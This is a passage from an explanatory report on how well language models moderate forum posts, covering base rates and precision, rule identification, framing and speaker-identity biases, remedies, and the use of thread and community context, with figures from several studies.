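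Majumdar and colleagues found examples less helpful. On randomly chosen posts, their best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.59 when given typical examples of each violation and 0.60 when given the full written policy. Using the past cases most similar to the new post as examples, which had worked for Jev, greatly reduced the scores.

The likely reason is how they chose the cases. For each of Bluesky's nine labels, they took the ten most similar posts that Bluesky had moderated, and they added only ten safe posts in total. A model shown about ninety violations and ten acceptable posts may well conclude that the next post is a violation too. Mazzoni and Failla instead took the five nearest posts, whatever the verdict. A forum's library should therefore include posts that its moderators reviewed and left up. *Case as Judge* likewise lists balance, along with accuracy, coverage and freshness,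 as a quality its results depend on.

Past decisions can become outdated when the rule changes. Once contempt for someone's livelihood counts as an attack, every old decision that cleared a remark like Daniel's has the wrong label until somebody changes it.

Examples also take time and money on every ruling, whereas a classifier uses them only in training. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the open model Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts with images per minute with the full policy, but only about ten with examples, some of which included images. The bill for labelling the whole benchmark was 2.7 times as high with examples as with the full policy for Gemini 3.5, and 32 times as high for GPT-5.6.

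### Catching a violation and naming the rule

Software can act on a ruling only if it has a predictable format. In an early test of GPT-3.5 on Reddit, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) required the model to give a yes or no, the numbers of any broken rules, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation. CoPE, the small model that Chakrabarti and colleagues trained to apply any written policy, returns only a 0 or a 1.

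When a system must also name the broken rule, its score depends partly on which rules it can choose from. In one version of the PluRule test, Jev was given earlier decisions but no written rules, and could choose only among the rules that appeared in those decisions. Its exact-match score on the full test set was 58.3%, compared with 53.6% when every rule was available. But it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations, down from 43.9%, because the shorter list often left out the correct rule. The overall score still rose because Jev cleared more comments, and half the comments in the test were acceptable.

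A model can detect nearly all violations of a policy but misidentify most of them. Given only the written policy, Laya caught 100% of the violations in HateModerate, but its exact-match score was 6.2%. It flagged almost every sentence, so its yes-or-no accuracy was 59.3%, the same as the share of sentences that were violations. Jev had the same problem to a lesser degree, catching 98.2% of violations but putting only 27.6% of them in the right category.

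A platform that hides posts without explanation might accept this. But Ruth needs to know which rule she broke if she wants to appeal, and a threat usually deserves a harsher penalty than an insult.

General models also do poorly at this. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% on PluRule when given only the comment and at best 57.7% with more context, while a system that judged every comment acceptable would score 50%. The test is hard because the acceptable comments come from the same discussions as the violations and communities differ in what they tolerate. Even so, these scores give little support for letting a model cite rules to users without review.

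On simple detection, System One Models are roughly level with an older trained classifier. The best version of Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers, classified 81.0% of the OLID tweets correctly and Jev 74.4%, although their F1 scores were almost equal. On HateXplain, Jev's F1 was 65.5% and Detoxify's at most 57.0%. Detoxify wasn't trained on either dataset, so this isn't a fair test of a classifier trained on a platform's own labels.

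OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* introduces a model that reads a policy and reasons about each post, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company recommends its model when the rules must change quickly, labels are scarce and speed matters less. A model of this type also gives reasons for its decisions, whereas a classifier gives a score such as "95%", which doesn't help a moderator work out why it flagged a post.

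Small models that read policies avoid some of the expense. CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second per post on a data-centre chip and can run on a single consumer graphics card. On its makers' own test, its F1 for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. On an outside test, both scored 84%. CoPE did worst on harassment, the category closest to the forum's rule, with an F1 of 73%. GPT-4o did much worse there: every post it flagged was harassment, but it caught only 17% of the harassing posts. Chakrabarti and Willner run the company behind CoPE, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model can match the best current ones.

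Majumdar and colleagues advise against assuming that a model already trained for safety work is the right choice. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to screen chatbot conversations, had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy raised its score only to 0.24.

### Setting the threshold

At a strict threshold, some systems still catch many more violations than others. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the toxicity of 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the results with those from Perspective API.

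| System | Flag at or above | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 out of 10 | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 9 out of 10 | 93% | 27% |
| Perspective API | 0.5 out of 1 | 68% | 61% |
| Perspective API | 0.9 out of 1 | 92% | 5% |

At about the same precision, GPT-4 caught roughly five times as many toxic comments as the classifier. But its ten-point scale was coarser, allowing only a few settings. System One Models return a probability, which permits finer adjustment. Jev's stated confidence was better than Laya's at indicating which rulings were right.

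The owner should choose the threshold using a sample of the forum's own labelled posts, and choose it again whenever the model changes. After OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023, median recall across Reddit communities dropped from 63% to 40% on the same prompts and comments, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A classifier or open model that the forum runs itself doesn't change until someone retrains it.

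### A million posts

In the earlier example, 2% of comments broke the rule, and a false-positive rate of 2% made most flags wrong. Now suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which only 1% break the rule, and that its system has a recall of 90% and the same false-positive rate. The system catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violations, but it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 acceptable posts. Precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%, so more than two in three flags are wrong.

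In general, if b is the share of posts that break the rule (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

When the share of posts that break the rules, b, is small, 1 − b is close to 1, and precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, f. Cutting f to 0.2% reduces the number of wrongly flagged posts to 1,980 and raises precision to 82%, even though the system catches no more violations.

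Test sets often contain equal numbers of violating and acceptable posts, partly because researchers would otherwise have to label a huge number of posts to find enough violations. The same two systems look very different on such a set.

| False-positive rate | Precision, 1% violations | Precision, 50% violations | Accuracy, 50% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31% | 98% | 94.0% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

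A tenfold difference in false accusations changes accuracy on the balanced test by less than one percentage point. The test has equal numbers of acceptable posts and violations, while the platform has 99 acceptable posts for each violation. Accuracy on live traffic is no better a guide, because the first system would classify about 97.9% of the million posts correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would classify about 99% correctly.

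Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and tested it on samples with equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments. In the median community, accuracy was 64%, precision 83% and recall 40%. They then tested it on comments from 62 of the communities in late 2023, keeping the real proportion of removals, which averaged about 2%. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, but precision fell from 83% to 6.2%.

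The averages imply that the model's false-positive rate was about 9% in both tests, and the drop in precision came almost entirely from the change in base rate. Recall, however, fell from 43% to 29%.

The students' results need the same correction. One group built a scam detector on GPT-4o and reported 75% accuracy, 90% precision and 58% recall on a test in which about half the messages came from scams. If one conversation in a hundred were a scam, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.

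Current models do better, but the effect remains. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which really were unsafe, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 both had an F1 of 0.92. On random posts, of which 2.7% were unsafe, they did much worse:

| System, on random Bluesky posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
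| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

The models beat Bluesky's system on F1, as Majumdar and colleagues emphasise, but Bluesky's system didn't flag any safe posts in this sample, so a platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer it. For a platform that sends flagged posts to reviewers, Gemini 3.5 looks far more useful. The sample of 1,000 random posts contained only about 27 unsafe ones, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger test.

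A model may be too expensive to run on every post, even if it is accurate enough. Running Gemini 3.5 with the full policy cost about $49 for 4,000 posts. At that rate, checking the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts that the researchers collected over ten months would cost about $14 million. A platform of that size would probably use a cheap classifier or small model first and send only doubtful posts to an expensive one. One student group tried this with scam chats, but its cheap first model often misjudged them.

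All these figures also depend on human labels, which are often doubtful. Willner recalled that when twelve experienced Facebook employees separately classified suspected child abuse images, they agreed only about 40% of the time. Kumar and colleagues reviewed comments that GPT-3.5 had apparently flagged by mistake in a Reddit community about world news, and sided with the model on 48% of them. The 6.2% precision figure is therefore low partly because moderators had missed violations.

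Grossman and colleagues report that the students, too, often decided on a second look that the model had been right. Such reviews can overstate a model's accuracy, because people recheck only the posts where it disagreed with the label and may read its explanation before deciding. A fairer check would give reviewers a mix of disputed and undisputed posts without showing them the model's verdict or the original label. It would also uncover violations that both the model and the original moderators had missed.

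## Testing whether the verdict changes with wording and framing

A model can score well on labelled posts and still change its ruling on a post when someone describes it differently. Suppose the model clears Daniel's remark that nobody will miss the shop. Ruth then reports the remark with the note "Daniel is mocking me for losing my business", and the model hides it. The model may have changed its ruling because the note revealed a relevant fact, that the shop belongs to someone in the thread, or only because the note used the word "mocking". The forum's owner needs to know which before relying on the second ruling.

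### Four kinds of inconsistency

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce "violation" once and "acceptable" the next time. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and can run the prompt several times to see how much the verdict still varies.

The wording of the instruction can also change the verdict, as when the owner replaces "Is this comment toxic?" with "Rate this comment's toxicity". Two models may disagree about the same post under the same instruction. A model's verdict may also depend on how a case is framed, changing with a title, a description of the speaker or a reporter's summary even when the relevant facts stay the same.

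Some changes of verdict are correct. If the full text shows that a commenter quoted "idiot" in order to report it, the comment doesn't break the forum's rule. Ruth's ownership of the shop matters because the rule covers contempt for a participant's livelihood. The speaker's identity can also matter, as on a forum that lets members of a group use a slur about themselves. But Daniel's political party has no bearing on whether he broke a rule against personal attacks. Which facts count depends on the rule, and the owner should list them before running any test. Otherwise the owner could too easily excuse any awkward change afterwards as sensitivity to context.

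### The form of the question

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues collected comments that human annotators had not labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, so every flag counted as a false positive. A smaller model sorted the comments by whether they contained an offensive term, such as an insult or a slur. GPT-4o then judged each comment both by answering yes or no to whether it was toxic and by rating its toxicity from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a flag.

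| Harmless comments flagged by GPT-4o | Yes or no, with offensive terms | Yes or no, without | Rating, with offensive terms | Rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate (several platforms) | 73.2% | 7.9% | 56.7% | 3.0% |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) | 35.8% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 48.8% | 5.6% | 17.5% | 0.9% |

Offensive terms greatly raise the error rate, but most harmless comments don't contain any. Comments without offensive terms made up 42% of false positives under the yes-or-no question and 24% under the rating. Wang and colleagues put the share at roughly half, which is too high for either total, though it reached 70% for news-site comments under the yes-or-no question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, flagged the comment "Yes you are." A forum therefore can't fix the problem just by teaching the model to tolerate swearing.

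The form of the question also mattered. On the 30,000 news-site comments, GPT-4o produced 2,263 false positives when it answered yes or no and 502 when it gave a rating. Counting a rating of 3 as a flag would have raised the second figure to 5,394. The owner can adjust the threshold for ratings but can't see or change the one implicit in a yes-or-no answer.

A model's verdict may also depend on whether a forum asks if a comment breaks the rule or if it complies. A consistent model that says yes to one question will say no to the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested four models from 2024 for this kind of consistency on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, although a summary of the preprint says GPT-4o was an exception. Dolan reports in *New research reveals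 hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) that the tendency also appeared with everyday quarrels taken from Reddit, and that people who answered the same questions did not share it.

If the tendency to answer no carried over to moderation, asking "Does this break the rule?" would let more comments through, and asking "Does this comply?" would flag more. It probably carries over only in part. Moral dilemmas come without a written rule and often have no right answer, so a habit of saying no can influence the answer more. It would have very little influence on whether "idiot" breaks a rule against name-calling. Daniel's remark is closer to a dilemma, and forums most need consistent rulings on remarks like his.

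Newer models still have this problem, and reversing the question can fail to reveal it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, "yes" is a verdict, a word and usually the first option, so any of these could cause a change of answer. Huang varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels separately. The largest biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models looked nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but they were biased toward one kind of verdict, and this bias persisted under different sets of labels. Presumably it had been cancelled out by the effects of the word and its position.

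Other studies find similar effects from details that a programmer might change without thinking. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that telling models the order and labels of the options were random did not reduce their bias toward particular positions and labels. That experiment asked for judgements of similarity, so it is mainly useful here as a warning against trying to correct a model's bias by instruction.

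*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four models different personality types in the prompt and asked them to label hate speech. The labels varied with the personality, substantially so for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. An owner who adds "You are a warm and outgoing moderator" to improve the tone of the notices may therefore change the rulings as well. Leaving instructions about tone out of the prompt that decides the case would be safer.

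### Seven systems and the same sentences

Changing the model can alter the verdict more than changing the prompt. For *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. They ran the sentences through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral. On a scale from 0 to 1, hateful sentences about "woke people" received an average score of 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

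Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's service flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. A score of 0.5 therefore counts as hate speech in OpenAI's system but as acceptable in Mistral's. Because the thresholds differ, the gap between two systems' average scores doesn't show how many sentences they would rule on differently.

Some of the disagreement is about policy. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. A forum could defend either result, depending on whether its rules prohibit praise for hate groups. Fasching and Lelkes supplied no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to compare the systems' built-in standards. A forum that states its own rule should see less disagreement, at least on cases the rule covers.

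Uneven treatment within a single system is harder to defend. Mistral Large, a general model, switched its verdict to "hate speech" at a score of about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians. The templates contain none of the irony or slang of real posts, and these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures won't apply to a forum today. But replacing one model with another in effect changes the policy, even if the written rule stays the same, so the forum's owner should repeat every test.

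### Fewer mistakes, but more lopsided ones

Wang and colleagues also compared eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on the news-site comments. Every model flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms, and larger models made fewer mistakes than smaller ones from the same group. The researchers then checked whether the remaining mistakes clustered around certain topics.

The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B on comments of fewer than ten words with no offensive terms. They had each model describe who had probably written each comment it had wrongly flagged, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate. The researchers used these descriptions to see which topics tended to appear in them. They did not treat them as the model's reasons for flagging the comments, since such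 explanations are unreliable.

Another program converted the topic, the comment and the imagined scenario into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close the topic was to each text. The relevance gap is

gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment).

A positive gap means that the model's scenario was closer to the topic than the comment was. The topic amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If 80% of scenarios moved toward politics and 20% moved away, the index would be 0.6. Wang and colleagues calculated the index separately for comments the model wrongly flagged and comments it correctly cleared, then subtracted the second from the first. If the index were 0.6 for wrongly flagged comments and 0.4 for cleared ones, the difference would be 0.2, meaning that the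 model brought in politics more when it wrongly flagged a comment.

All three models had strongly positive contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics, and much weaker contrasts for racial topics. GPT-4 Turbo had a lower false-positive rate than the other two models but a stronger contrast on debate, conspiracy and politics. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more advanced model can make fewer mistakes even though its mistakes are more skewed.

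A model can make fewer mistakes overall and still treat groups less equally. Suppose two models each check 5,000 harmless political comments and 5,000 harmless comments about other things. The first wrongly flags 100 of each. The second wrongly flags 80 of the political comments and 20 of the others. The second model makes half as many mistakes and does better on both groups, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless political comment as a harmless comment about something else. Most forum owners would still prefer it. On a forum about town-council decisions, though, nearly every comment is political, so the owner should expect an error rate near the 1.6% for political comments rather than the overall 1%.

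It is less certain that GPT-4 Turbo is like the second model. The measure depends on the scenarios a model writes, and a model may produce scenarios with more definite topics simply because it writes better. The comparison with correctly cleared comments removes some of that effect, but perhaps not all of it.

In their other, more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues put five different introductions before each of 5,000 harmless comments and asked the three models for toxicity ratings. Since the comments stayed the same, differences in the flag rate came from the introductions.

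| Introduction to the comment | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, "someone commented" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, "a colleague commented" | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, "a politician commented" | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, "a Democrat commented" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, "a Republican commented" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

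The introductions changed the speaker as well as the topic, so the difference between the "politics" and "workplace" rows could come from either. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the party differs. All three models flagged more comments when the supposed writer was a Republican. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 107 comments in that case and 68 in the other. A rule about toxic language gives a model no reason to judge speakers by their party's reputation, even if it does so to interpret an ambiguous comment.

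GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared the most balanced of the three models on the topic measure, but its flag rate more than doubled when the introduction changed from neutral to Republican. GPT-4 Turbo's rose by only eight comments in 5,000. The experiment is good evidence that framing changes verdicts, but it does not confirm that the model with the fewest errors is the most easily swayed.

### Counting the verdicts that flip

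Flag rates can hide changes in both directions. Suppose a forum tests 5,000 comments under a neutral framing and a political one, and the model flags 200 under the first and 300 under the second. The increase of 100 is a net change, so the model may also have stopped flagging some comments under the political framing.

| | Political framing: flagged | Political framing: cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral framing: flagged | 140 | 60 |
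| Neutral framing: cleared | 160 | 4,640 |

Under the political framing, the flag rate across the 5,000 comments rises from 4% to 6%, a net change of two percentage points. But the framing newly flags 160 comments and clears 60 that were flagged before, so 220 verdicts change, a flip rate of 4.4%.

The 4.4% figure can understate the effect of framing, because most comments are so plainly harmless that no framing would get them flagged. Among the 360 comments the model flagged at least once, the verdict depended on the framing for 61%. The verdict changed in one direction for 160 comments and in the other for 60. That split is far too uneven to be noise alone, which would move about as many comments from flagged to cleared as from cleared to flagged.

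Wang and colleagues published net changes, not flip rates, but the standard errors of those changes allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts flipped. The "Democrat" introduction raised Llama's flag rate from 5.56% to 5.74%, an increase of nine comments out of 5,000. The standard error of this paired comparison is large enough that around 200 verdicts must have changed, nearly half of them from flagged to cleared. Someone who looked only at the flag rates would conclude that the introduction had made almost no difference.

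An owner can test this by taking real posts from the forum, including many borderline ones, and writing a second version of each that changes only details the rule treats as irrelevant. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should check that the relevant facts are the same in both versions. The model then rules on both with the same instruction and settings, and the owner counts how many verdicts changed in each direction, overall and for each topic or group that might be at a disadvantage.

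The test also needs a baseline, because without one every changed verdict looks like an effect of framing. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same definition of a flip rate on medical, legal and personal dilemmas, and compared each framing with a plain paraphrase. In three small open models, framings that emphasised different values changed 36–47% of decisions, while paraphrases changed about 18–21%. More vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

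The high rates for values should be discounted somewhat, because Hwang and colleagues aimed each framing at the option the model had not chosen and so measured resistance to a deliberate push. The framings may also have changed some of the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". Whether the post is harmful is much of what a moderator has to decide, so a different verdict on the reworded version might be reasonable.

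A low flip rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that approves every post has a flip rate of zero. The owner should therefore include some pairs in which the verdict ought to change, such as an insult and a complaint that quotes it, and check accuracy on both versions.

### Named authors and emotional headlines

Forum software often passes the model a username or profile along with a post, and this information may influence the model's verdict. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. When the models saw no source, average agreement was above 90%. When the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6% overall and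 24% on international politics.

In one case, DeepSeek gave the same statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning text included the claim that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had marked the statement down because its author seemed unlikely to hold that view.

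A moderator should often leave up posts that it disagrees with, so the size of the effect on agreement doesn't transfer to moderation. The mechanism might, because a model that associates a group with certain beliefs could also interpret its members' posts differently. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) offers more direct evidence. It added explicit statements or dialect cues about the speaker's ethnicity to posts, and four models of the time changed some of their hate-speech verdicts. How often they did so depended on the cue, the ethnicity and the size of the model.

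How a post presents an event can have a similar influence. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote five Chinese headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four current Chinese models to rate how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. Compared with a neutral headline, emotional headlines with approximate numbers raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, while positive headlines lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52.

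The models also rated headlines with a negative verb as more misleading. That may be correct, since they were rating the headline, and its wording had changed. The change in the event's severity rating is better evidence of a framing effect, because the event was the same. When the models also received the article, the severity bias shrank by 54–80% but did not disappear.

A moderator does something similar when judging how dangerous a reported threat is, or how urgently a case needs attention. Deciding whether a headline breaks a rule against clickbait is different, because the wording itself is what breaks the rule. A shift of 0.7 points changes a ruling only if the rating is close enough to the threshold. If the threshold is 4, the shift would push a post rated 3.6 over it, but not a post rated 1.5. Zhou and Zhang reported average ratings but no confidence intervals or flip rates, so their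 results don't show how many posts would be wrongly removed.

### Templates, votes and training

The simplest remedy is a fixed template. Software uses it to give the model the same question in the same form for every post, leaving out the author's name unless the rule needs it. This prevents accidental differences between cases, but it also applies any bias in the template to all of them. If the question favours "no", every borderline comment will benefit, which is equal treatment but may not be what the rule requires. A template also doesn't standardise the wording of the post itself or of Ruth's report about it.

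More detail in the template can help. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models for eight biases, including framing, and found that detailed prompts reduced most of them by up to 14.9%, although one got worse. Just telling a model to be fair is less promising. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to evaluate objectively raised the flip rate in all three models from between 22% and 32% to just over 50%, which is about what choosing randomly between the two options would produce. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made things worse. These were small models, and the largest ones may follow such instructions better, but an owner should measure the effect.

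A template can also avoid asking for a yes or no. Huang let models state their decisions in ordinary prose and had a separate model convert them into verdicts. Two model judges from different families agreed on 99.3% of these conversions, and the verdicts mostly matched a separate graded measure of each model's position. This method requires a second call per post but no redesign of the model.

Another option is to ask under several framings and take a vote. If each of three framings independently gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But rulings from one model are not independent. If a model wrongly flags a remark about Republicans under every framing, the majority verdict will also be wrong. The framings should therefore bias the model in different directions, for example by asking once whether the post breaks the rule and once whether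 it complies. Fasching and Lelkes suggest combining different models for a similar reason, though they did not test this.

To prevent wrongful removals, the owner needs to recheck only the flagged posts. In the worked example, repeating the test on the 200 flagged comments under the other framing would show that 60 of them were doubtful. It would miss the 160 that only the political framing flags, so it wouldn't help much with violations that slip through. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which summarises Germani and Spitale's work, similarly recommends asking twice, once with the source and once without. If the answers disagree, the check doesn't show which is right, but a person could usefully review the case.

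In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models consider the opposite framing of a question, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise their first attempt. On a test of social stereotypes, this reduced the gap in bias between positive and negative framings by 92% on average across eight open models. Ordinary instructions against prejudice lowered the average bias but often left that gap in place. However, the gap is a difference between two averages, so, like a net change in flag rates, it can be close to zero while individual answers still flip. The procedure also needs several model calls for each ruling, so a large platform might reserve it for appeals.

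The most ambitious remedy is to train a model on pairs of framings that share a correct verdict. Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues found the tendency to say no in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version before chatbot training. This suggests that training can introduce the bias, so different training might avoid it. Hwang and colleagues instead adjusted a model's internal representations while it was running, which reduced the average flip rate from 29% to 13% in Llama but only from 22% to 18% in Mistral. Forums that rent a commercial model can't use this method because they have no access to the model's internals.

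Training a model to ignore how people present a case may also teach it to ignore details that matter, such as quotation marks showing that a user is quoting the word "idiot" rather than insulting someone. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases to remove is itself an ethical decision, since people's mental shortcuts often serve them well. This objection is weaker in moderation than in general advice because a written rule already settles part of that choice. It still applies where the rule is vague, because the training examples would then determine the policy without anyone having discussed it.

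### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of automated moderation can fairly reply that human reviewers would also fail many of these tests. Even the experienced Facebook employees whom Willner described often disagreed with one another. Zhou and Zhang also showed headlines to 20 people, who rated those with a negative verb 0.76 points more misleading than neutral ones. The four models' increases ranged from 0.33 to 1.06. It makes no sense to demand a flip rate of zero from a model when the alternative is an overworked person whose judgments also shift with wording.

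The human participants in Cheung and colleagues' experiments were much steadier than the models when the wording of a dilemma changed, and they did not share the models' lean toward "no". A forum would have to compare its own model and reviewers on the same pairs of differently worded cases. No reviewer should see both versions of a case, because someone who remembers the first will try to be consistent. Zhou and Zhang avoided this by showing each participant only one headline per event.

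One human reviewer may be hard on Republicans and another on Democrats. If the forum assigns posts at random, some of that bias evens out, but any bias that all the reviewers share remains. A single model has the same bias on every post, and if many forums use that model, someone whose posts it tends to misclassify will have the same trouble on all of them.

A model is much easier to test than human reviewers are. It can rule on 5,000 pairs overnight without remembering any of them, and the owner can change the prompt and repeat the test the next day, so owners have little excuse for not testing one. If the reviewers change their verdict on 6% of pairs and the model on 4.4%, the model is more consistent, but the owner still has something to fix if most of the model's changes go against one party.

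## Giving the model enough context

A model can rule consistently and still be wrong because it lacks a fact the ruling depends on. If someone in the cycle-lane thread wrote to Daniel, "You must work for the council," no moderator could rule on that sentence alone.

If Daniel has just explained how a shop applies for a loading bay, the sentence is probably a compliment. If he has just argued for the lane, it is more likely an accusation that the council pays him to say so. The speaker might be Daniel's colleague in the planning office, teasing him, or Daniel might be quoting the line to complain that he hears it whenever he cites a figure. If the remark is addressed to someone who has spent all afternoon calling the council crooks, it is a joke. If it is an accusation, whether it breaks a rule depends on the community. The cycle-lane forum bans insults and contempt, so the remark may well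 stay up there, but Reddit's Santa Monica community has a rule against calling people paid shills without proof.

Most systems for detecting toxic or hateful speech would miss these differences. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), they usually classify a comment without the thread or even the comment it replies to.

### What a forum can supply

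| Context | What it can settle | Privacy cost | Money | New source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | Whom a reply addresses, quotation, irony | Bystanders' posts also go to the model's provider | Grows quickly with thread length | The model may blame one person for the tone of the others |
| Community's rules | What this community allows | Almost none | The same extra text with every post | The model fills gaps in vague rules with its own standards |
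| Earlier rulings | How moderators read a vague rule | Removed posts stay in use | Labelling, searching and longer prompts | Old prejudice and inconsistency carry over |
| Image description | What a picture shows | Faces and places become searchable text | An extra model call per image | The description may leave out the symbol that matters |
| Author history | Repeat offences, relation to the target | A profile of one person's views and habits | Searching and longer prompts | A bad record may count against a harmless post |

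Processing adds up quickly if software sends the model each new comment along with everything before it. For a thread of 40 comments, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 comments. Sending each new comment with only its parent keeps the total to 79.

Using an author's history intrudes most on privacy, and it may not improve the rulings. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system for recognising reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves in solidarity. The system used a language model to estimate from people's posts and profiles how likely they were to be LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish posts, it did about as well as a strong classifier that made no such guesses. A forum that copied this method would compile guesses about its members' sexuality for no clear gain.

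### Rules that hold in one community

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses paired Reddit comments to test how well models apply each community's own rules. The researchers found 13,371 violations in 1,989 communities by looking for public comments in which moderators told someone which rule they had broken.

In one of the comments, from Santa Monica, a user tells another "You must work for Dell" and calls a third person a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited the rule about paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users. The comment arguably breaks both rules, but the test accepts only one answer. Still, the mistake fits a pattern. GPT-5.2 was right 69% of the time on rules about civility and 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort posts, both below the 50% it would have got by clearing every comment.

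Kachwala and colleagues always gave the model the community's rules and added other context one piece at a time. The added context helped a little overall, but the gain differed between the two kinds of comment.

| GPT-5.2 received | Violations matched to the right rule | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Comment and rules | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Plus earlier comments | 42.8% | 69.7% |
| Plus the original post | 42.2% | 72.4% |
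| Plus labels showing who wrote what | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| Plus images | 42.6% | 72.7% |

The added context mostly helped people whose comments broke no rules. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 1.9 points, so the change from any single addition could be noise. With the same additions, the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B matched more violations to the right rule (32.6%, up from 24.1%) but cleared fewer acceptable comments (64.3%, down from 75.1%). It had mainly become more likely to flag any comment as a violation, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

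The gains are probably small because the thread doesn't contain the missing information. A model can learn from r/RoastMe's description that members post there to be insulted. But what counts as "low effort" in a community depends mostly on its moderators' habits. Earlier rulings can convey those habits, and they did help Jev, though Mazzoni and Failla warn that the rulings may also pass on past bias. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, instead trained small models to pick the broken rule from a community's full list. These models outperformed earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules that were not in the training data.

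PluRule probably makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts a comment as acceptable if no moderator objected, and moderators miss some violations. It also leaves out posts that moderators removed without comment, which tend to be the most serious violations.

### When the parent comment misleads

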